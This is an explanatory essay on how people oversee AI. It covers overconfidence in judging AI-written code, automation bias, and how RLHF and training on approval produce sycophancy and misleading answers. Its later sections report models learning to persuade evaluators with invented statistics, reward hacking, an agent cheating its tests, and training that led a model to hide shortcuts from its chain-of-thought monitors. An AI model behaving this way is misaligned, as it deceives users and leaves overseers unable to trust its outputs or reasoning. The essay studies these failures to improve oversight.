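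People's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Their ratings of their own understanding drop after they try to explain, and a later calculation from two of the original studies put the drop at about half a standard deviation. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

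Psychologists disagree about what causes the illusion. Keil proposes that people know roughly what kind of thing they are dealing with and mistake this for knowing the details. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people hear "How does this work?" as the easier question "Can I use it?" In an experiment with 255 students, Gaviria and Corredor found that the illusion was larger among those who did worse on memory tasks and smaller among those who scored higher on analytical thinking, though these results were exploratory.

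Either explanation would apply to a developer who has used an agent's new payment function all afternoon. They know what the function does and may feel that they also know how it works. AI can also strengthen this feeling by explaining things on demand. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three versions that made people think harder, for example by giving hints. Among the 85 participants, the standard chatbot produced a strong sense of understanding but the least measured learning.

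Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered the gaps in their knowledge by writing an explanation. Reading an AI's explanation is much easier and may not expose those gaps.

### Confident judgements of AI-written code

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether written explanations help. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's output breaks some rule. One function returned the items two lists have in common, each listed once. The wrong assertion required repeats to be kept, so if 1 appeared twice in the first list, it rejected the correct output. About nine in ten programmers who saw the correct assertion accepted it, but only one in ten who saw the wrong one noticed the error.

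Overall, the programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the wrong ones, which gives a signal detection sensitivity (*d′*) of only about 0.6. Much of their success with correct assertions therefore came from a readiness to accept whatever they saw. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

Comments explaining the assertions made no overall difference to accuracy. Comments that left out part of the rule led to worse judgements than exact comments did. Yet people felt more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). A vague explanation may be especially reassuring because it gives the reader less to disagree with.

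### An agent whose mistakes passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to each do six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They could hand in a task only after the code passed a set of tests that, according to the instructions, covered only basic functionality.

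The agent's first attempt was correct on two of the six tasks. On another two, it contained a silent defect, a mistake the tests did not detect. On the last two, it failed the tests, and a comment explained what was wrong.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. In the first half of the session, their ratings averaged 4.30 after a fix and 4.12 after a miss. In the second half, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

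Dissanayake and colleagues went through the records of each task to find where the checking had stopped. Few of the misses came from not checking at all. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero.

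| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The largest group of failures, 23 of 43, came from people who checked without looking for any particular mistake. Such a check feels diligent, and finding nothing seems like a good reason to be confident.

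The overall catch rate is a poor guide to programming in general, because the rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% on the hardest to 75% on the refund task. The tasks were also short, and one participant said the work seemed too unimportant to deserve much effort. But low effort doesn't explain the high confidence, because someone who knows they have barely looked could report being unsure.

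Participants who often gave agents long tasks were no better at catching defects than those who rarely did, but skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Kaufman and Murali, however, found no benefit from Python expertise.

Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first half, mainly because they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. Their confidence barely changed. Dissanayake and colleagues take this as a failure to recalibrate. Participants did fail to adjust how confident they felt, but that confidence was better justified in the second half because their work had improved. One participant had begun to suspect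 a trap in the questions, which developers rarely do in ordinary work.

A visible failure also seemed to make people check more carefully, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success was enough to make people relax again, but call the evidence preliminary because only six people contributed to the second figure.

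The 9% catch rate is also too low to fit the explanation that people's alertness simply wore off. People caught about 40% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure in that half of the session, so the rate should have returned to about that level. Some of the difference is probably chance, or due to who the six people were.

### Signs that a check worked

Time was a much better sign of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the code rather than looking for the defect. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had nothing to repair, but they still took longer when they rejected a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). When the assertion was correct, right and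 wrong judgements took about the same time.

In the coding sessions, people who fixed a silent defect also paused more. They spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with about 43% for those who missed it. The people who fixed it may have been using that time to read or think. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish the two groups, and eye movements and heart rate weren't reliable signs either.

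People's ratings of their own thoroughness were useful when compared with their usual ratings. Those who generally rated themselves as thorough had not checked more than others, but when someone rated themselves higher than usual, they had generally spent longer and run the code more often. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the defect. Ten rated themselves higher on that task, and one rated themselves lower.

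They gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have made some of them feel they had been thorough. Even so, "Did you check this more carefully than you usually do?" seems a better question to ask a reviewer than "Are you sure?", because people can remember whether they skipped a step but don't have the information to know whether they missed a defect.

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten developers to think aloud as they judged assertions. The developers made 11 wrong judgements, 7 of them in the 12 cases where they relied partly on intuition. Many looked for an example that would break the assertion, but usually only after they had begun to suspect it. A reviewer who looked for such an example every time would also test work that seemed fine, where the silent defects are.

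### Noticing that a system has got worse

Sometimes an overseer has to notice that the whole system has become unreliable. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with 48 participants: 37.5% were final-year medical students, 40% were doctors in specialist training and 23% were experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They had read in the instructions that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

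Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the advice was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they rejected the advice. They followed it 42% of the time. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided people.

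A randomly chosen half of the participants answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answers. Their unaided accuracy showed no clear decline over the four blocks, so the vigilance decrement can't easily explain why their final answers got worse. Instead, the advice led them to change correct answers to wrong ones.

Having people answer before they saw the advice, a form of cognitive forcing, showed no sign of the expected benefit. In the last block, people who answered first got 52% of their final classifications right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Each group had only 24 people, so the gap could be due to chance.

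Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 37.5% reported this.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who gave their own answers first, confidence in those unaided answers had clearly fallen by the third block, although the answers were no worse. Their trust in the AI had not clearly fallen until the fourth block. The AI's high advertised accuracy may have led people to assume they were wrong whenever they disagreed with it.

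That was a reasonable inference given their instructions. Suppose a participant is right 75% of the time unaided, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in ten recordings | Share of disagreements where the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.7 | 11% |
| 90% | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 67% |
| 50% | 5 | 75% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 100% |

Someone who believes the advertised figure should side with the AI in about eight of every nine disagreements, so no single disagreement can show them that the AI has failed. They would have to notice that disagreements had become more frequent, and the difference between three and five in ten recordings is easy to miss without keeping count. By the last block, though, they would disagree with the AI about three quarters of the time. To keep blaming themselves, they would have to believe that their own judgment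 had suddenly become worse than chance.

The evidence for self-doubt is tentative. Participants rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only twice per block, so a fall in trust was harder to detect. By the end, both had fallen by about the same amount, a little over a third of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers call these findings exploratory.

The design has other limits. Every participant met the blocks in the same order, and real systems seldom go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so that block mixes two kinds of malfunction. Only the group that answered first provided an unaided score. A doctor in a clinic would know more about the patient but have less time.

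### Judging answers and one's own reliance on them

Chatbot users face a simpler version of the problem when they estimate whether a single answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. It grouped answers by confidence and measured the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right. The gap was much larger for people who read the models' standard explanations than for the models, mostly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about reliability that the explanations left out.

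People also misjudge how much an AI has influenced them. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) had 342 Chinese undergraduates answer reasoning questions. All gave an initial answer, and two thirds then discussed the question with ChatGPT before giving a final one. Access to ChatGPT raised their confidence, and students accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations even after answering on their own. Their reports of how much they had relied on ChatGPT matched their chat logs poorly. A short prompt to reflect before the final answer cut acceptance of wrong recommendations to 40% and made the reports more accurate.

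People can also be underconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a later six-question test, and on average they scored between half a point and one point higher than they expected. Their confidence also helped distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time for people who had not used AI and 70% for those who had used an ordinary assistant, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. But *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review, cites another study in which AI tools reduced people's general overconfidence while sometimes making their self-assessments less precise.

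People may therefore judge their own work fairly well and misjudge it mainly when an AI has done part of it. Long practice teaches people how it feels to be unsure of a sum or a spelling. When an AI supplies the answer, they don't experience the difficulty that would normally make them doubt it.

### Misjudged gains from AI

The same contrast appears in people's estimates of how much time AI saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them.

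| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved only 7.5, a difference that could be due to chance. They accurately predicted how long they would take without AI but underestimated how long they would take with it. Writing the request took an average of 49 seconds. Reading and using the answer took another 38, which was almost as long as people had predicted the whole task would take with AI. On the easiest versions of the task, AI made people ten seconds slower.

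Experience with AI didn't correct the mistake. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The people who had used AI also believed more strongly that it was faster. Choosing it may still have been reasonable, because people found the tasks less effortful with AI, though the difference was smaller than they had predicted.

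Professionals have made similar errors on much longer tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated a 20% cut, but AI had increased their completion time by 19%.

AI tools have improved a great deal since then. In February, METR (2026), the research organisation behind that experiment, estimated that developers who returned for a later round took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time. The true gains may well be larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

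People still report much larger gains than these measurements show. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. An overseer who believes an agent has made them three times as fast will probably take on more work than they have time to check.

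Developers' forecasts do have some value, however. TFD (2026) reanalysed the later data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, compared with 6% overall. The forecasts were poorly calibrated but gave some indication of which tasks AI would speed up more, so a manager could use them to decide which tasks to give to an agent, but not to estimate how much time would be left for review.

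## Training AI systems on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater's mistakes can affect everyone who uses the trained model, whereas a reviewer who wrongly accepts a piece of code usually harms one project.

### How a preference becomes a trait

In the first step of RLHF, people read a request and two answers from a model, then choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model replaces human raters in this step because it needs far more judgements than people could give.

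Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%, and two points higher, 88%.

Developers usually also limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. In this version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

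Suppose a model gives a confident wrong answer to a hard question 30% of the time and a cautious right answer 70% of the time. If raters shown both answers choose the wrong one 60% of the time, the reward model will score the wrong answer higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. Each unit of training strength will then multiply the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5.

Suppose instead that raters choose the right answer 80% of the time when they are attentive, but tiredness makes them pick at random between the two answers in half of all choices. They still choose the right answer 65% of the time overall, so each unit of training strength multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54.

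| Strength of training (*β*) | Wrong answers if raters lean towards confidence | Wrong answers if half of the choices are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 19% |
| 5 | 76% | 2% |
| 10 | 96% | Under 0.1% |

Raters who choose between two answers at random favour neither, so their choices slow the training down without changing its direction. But if raters consistently prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time, training eventually makes the model give that answer almost every time.

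In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested real reward models by reversing some of the human choices they learned from. Reversing a random 10% reduced the accuracy of their predictions by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu had to reverse about 16% of the choices for a small model, and 33% for a larger one, to halve the average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were closest in quality, where raters probably make most of their mistakes, nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30% with the clearest difference left most of it intact.

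Developers might not notice the damage. Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a question. A model trained on data with half of the choices reversed picked no better than chance, but the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of answers increased.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal mistakes either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate. The result suggests that raters hold many of these preferences weakly and can produce a reason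 for either answer. It doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating.

### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training on approval can make models harder to judge. In most earlier studies of misleading models, researchers told the models to deceive people or planted faults in them. Wen and colleagues instead trained models in a fairly standard way and had people judge their answers from before and after training.

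In a reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging and earned more for correct decisions.

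The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models, and the other had learned from people's judgements of arguments in the same reading task.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
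|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions does not explain why evaluators accepted more wrong answers. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing.

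Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, they were more consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations from the passage. Wrong programs written after training passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas earlier ones had usually failed the first. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on those tests. In one example, evaluators could easily find the fault in the original model's program, which passed 58% of a full set of tests, but they accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 27%.

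Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the results, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers rewarded a model for correctness instead of approval, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore arose because what earned a reward differed from what was correct. A model can learn to mislead people without intending to deceive them, because training strengthens whatever behavior raises its score.

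The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval than it looks, because the training used no human ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule after evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule matched evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). But a model trained to pass simple tests will naturally do well with evaluators who write such tests.

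Evaluators also had only three minutes, while the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They therefore had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. This represents hurried rating fairly well, but experts with a whole afternoon might have done much better. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and are now old.

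No direct replication with human evaluators seems to have appeared, and later work has mostly studied the mechanism. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats invented references as a case of reward hacking, scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Someone has to look up an answer's references to tell whether they support it, and the people who collect preferences usually skip that time-consuming step.

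That study also builds on a test by Wen and colleagues of a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading answers that arise by accident.

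### Models that agree with their users

Raters also reward agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or endorse what they believe, even when it is wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models said on average that the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Although Reddit users can misjudge a conflict, a difference this large is hard to explain by their harshness alone.

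In a second part of the research, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either agreeable or more willing to disagree. Compared with the other group, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot were about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment with 804 people who read about invented conflicts found the same pattern. Both experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, and some people may have changed their minds later.

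These results are consistent with other research. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a study in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people again rated the agreeable answers higher. However, not every change of answer under pressure is harmful. The same paper cites a test on medical and mathematical questions in which 58.2% of cases were classed as sycophantic, but models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

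Users may prefer agreement without training passing that preference on to AI systems. Shapira and colleagues tested whether it does, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by writing "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions.

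Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The increase was larger when there were more replies to choose from. Training on human preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy where raters have rewarded replies that correct the mistake. The effect also depends on the model's knowledge, because a model that almost never agrees with a particular mistake produces few agreeing replies for training to reinforce.

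Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason is common, the bias should be strongest when users rate answers to their own questions, as they do when they click a chatbot's thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues propose this but have not tested it. A case from April 2025 is consistent with the idea. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

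Developers can subtract points from the reward when a model agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. Applying the penalty requires a program that reliably recognises agreement, but agreement is hard to recognise when the user only implies the belief and the model endorses it by going along with the question.

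### Training that acts on written reasoning

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less useful to overseers. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put pressure directly on this reasoning. Google looked for signs of shortcuts, meaning ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly.

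During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would therefore have thought its conduct was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

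In a comparable run where training no longer took the reasoning into account, the frequency of such words stayed about the same, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The rise in shortcuts may have had another cause, since models often discover more of them as training continues. The run was small and did not produce a released model.

No human rater was involved, so overseers can lose useful evidence even when no one has misjudged an answer. Whenever training rewards or punishes the text that overseers read, the model can satisfy the training by changing that text instead of its behavior.

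It is unclear how much training pressure on a model's written reasoning would make that reasoning less likely to reveal misconduct. OpenAI accidentally graded the written reasoning of some models during training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT means "chain of thought", the written reasoning) reports no clear loss in how well the reasoning revealed misconduct, though OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company still expects that enough pressure would cause such a loss, and it still tries to avoid grading the reasoning.

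Anthropic has more than once accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write out before answering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents can lead overseers to miss bad behaviour, or to see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. New models that learn from an affected model's reasoning could also learn to leave things out of their own.

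### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues are concerned that the approvals people give AI agents at work could have a similar effect. They describe a possible feedback loop. An overseer with approval fatigue starts to accept any plan that reads well. The developer counts these approvals as successes and trains the next version on them. That version produces more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are easier to skim, so overseers check even less.

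Several parts of this loop have evidence behind them, though of uneven quality.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Overseers check less after many requests | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, though fatigue may not be the reason |
| They accept work that reads well | Experiments on fluent but wrong answers, and developers' own accounts of trusting a sensible plan |
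| Developers train agents on these approvals | They train chatbots on user ratings, but there is little public evidence about permission prompts |
| Training on approval makes output more convincing | The experiments of Wen and colleagues, with small models and short tasks |
| More convincing output weakens checking further | The same evaluators made more mistakes, but nobody has followed overseers through several versions of an agent |

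The third link is the most doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A company can use these figures to choose between versions of a product without training on them directly. But if it keeps releasing the version that users reject least, the effect over time could be much the same as training on the figures.

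Fatigue could teach an agent to write misleading plans only if it made overseers favour some plans over others. An overseer who approves everything gives good and bad plans the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the approvals. But suppose tired overseers read only the summary, and approve 95% of plans with a polished summary and 85% of plans with a plain one, whatever the plans would do. Training would then reward the agent for polishing its summaries. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing which features of a plan predict approval early and late in a working day.

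Users' ratings may be a poor way to correct an AI system's behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude, which found that people rated conversations favourably even when their beliefs or actions became less consistent with reality. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that each round of human comments may put more pressure on an agent to agree. If so, a user who keeps correcting an agent may end up with one that defends the user's mistakes. This argument assumes that human input often pushes towards agreement instead of accuracy, which will depend on how much the user knows.

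### Do AI raters and automatic tests remove the problem?

Besides human ratings, developers now train models on the results of automatic tests and on ratings from other AI models, which often follow written rules. Some researchers think this solves the problems of training on human approval. Shapira and colleagues consider their results a reason to use feedback that doesn't come from human preferences, since a model can't learn a rater's preference for agreement if no rater is involved. The argument is very strong where a computer can check the whole answer, as with a formal mathematical proof. Results from the model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for true correctness also support it.

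However, most tests cover only part of what people want. Training with two automatic tests taught the programming model in that study to write convincing but wrong programs. While being trained to make programs pass their tests, an OpenAI agent discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of the training tasks. Another AI model that read the agent's reasoning was very good at flagging these attempts. But people had written the tests without foreseeing the cheating, so human limits had affected the training before any rating took place.

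AI raters make mistakes of their own. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, far less often than people did, though the models could reread what they had written. When Wu explicitly used social pressure to change the models' minds, the typical model yielded about 91% of the time. This weakness may matter little in a training run, where an AI rater seldom faces such pressure. It would matter more if the answers contained persuasive appeals, which are also a concern when AI debaters try to convince a human judge.

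An AI rater doesn't get tired, but if it has a consistent error, the error affects every example it rates. Ten copies of that rater would all share the error, whereas the biases of ten people with different tastes may partly cancel out. Many AI raters have themselves learned from human preferences, and people write the rules that AI raters follow.

People also decide whether an AI rater is good enough, often by measuring how closely it agrees with human raters. Suppose people judge 80% of a set of answers correctly. An AI rater that is always right will agree with them 80% of the time, and one that copies all their mistakes will agree 100% of the time. A developer who goes by agreement will choose the rater that copies the mistakes. To identify the accurate one, the developer needs some answers that someone has checked more slowly and carefully.

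## Designing the overseer's job

Careful checking takes time that someone has to pay for and depends on how employers and software designers arrange the work. They decide what appears on the screen first, how many requests one person handles and whether anyone measures what that person misses. Researchers have tested some of these arrangements with AI, but the evidence for others comes only from hospitals and airports.

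### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing procedures make people reason for themselves before or while they see an AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a short "diagnostic time-out" makes a doctor reconsider a first impression.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential early test with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. Two groups saw its suggestions straight away. Three groups each faced a different form of cognitive forcing. One had to click a button to see the suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and the third had to answer first and then decide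 whether to change their answer. A sixth group worked without AI.

The forcing groups relied less on wrong suggestions than the groups that saw suggestions straight away, but they still followed some they would have avoided working alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The procedure also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, who are the least inclined to check. An employer can impose an unpopular procedure on staff, but users of a consumer product will often switch it off, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

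Later results are mixed. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, answering first showed no benefit, while Ren's short prompt to reflect led students to accept fewer wrong recommendations.

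Answering before seeing the AI's answer lets people notice when the AI disagrees with them, but someone who believes the AI is 96% accurate will usually defer to it. If the procedure instead makes people reject more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, as it seems to have done with the veterinary radiologists, it does more harm than good when the AI is nearly always right.

### Warning people that the AI may be wrong

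A warning requires much less effort than a forcing procedure. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments where people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a picture had more dark or light cells. An AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, always those with the same 60–40 split. The participants then classified 25 more pictures alone.

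In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Errors on pictures where the AI was wrong | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (175 people) | 13% | 29% | – |
| Second (198 people) | 17% | 30% | – |
| Third (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

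The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no clear difference in the third, which repeated the second and added a group without AI. Wording may matter too. Another group in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information, and made errors on 20% of these pictures. That error rate was between those of the other two groups and not clearly different from either.

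Ignorance of the AI's faults doesn't explain the errors, because people can know how often a system fails without recognising a failure on the screen. In the first experiment, the group given no information about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice more than the other two groups did. Yet this group's estimate afterwards of how often the AI had been wrong, 22%, was the closest to the true 17%.

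People continued to make some errors after the AI was removed. In the last phase of the third experiment, people who had never received AI advice misclassified 6% of the same kind of picture, compared with 15% of those who had received it with a warning and 24% of those who had received it without one. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from adopting the AI's bias. The second experiment supports this, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups in the third could be due to chance.

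The warnings did not make people reject good advice, but the task was so easy that anyone who doubted the AI could look at the picture and count. On a hard diagnosis, a person who distrusts the advice may have nothing better to replace it with.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Designers had hoped that explanations would help people recognise wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and don't examine each one.

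A larger study with clinicians found that a model's explanations gave little protection against its bias. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced it by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance. The highlighting often marked areas unrelated to the illness, which should have shown the clinicians that the model was flawed.

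Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. In five experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. When a maze was hard, showing the AI's proposed route reduced over-reliance on the AI, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. In easy mazes the route made little difference, since people could check the answer without it. Explanations helped less when they took more effort to use, and paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

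The earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile gives the same result. If the AI is right 90% of the time and each right answer saves an hour, a fairly good checker should spend at most two and a half minutes on a check. An explanation that cuts the check from five minutes to one makes checking worthwhile for a person who was previously right to skip it.

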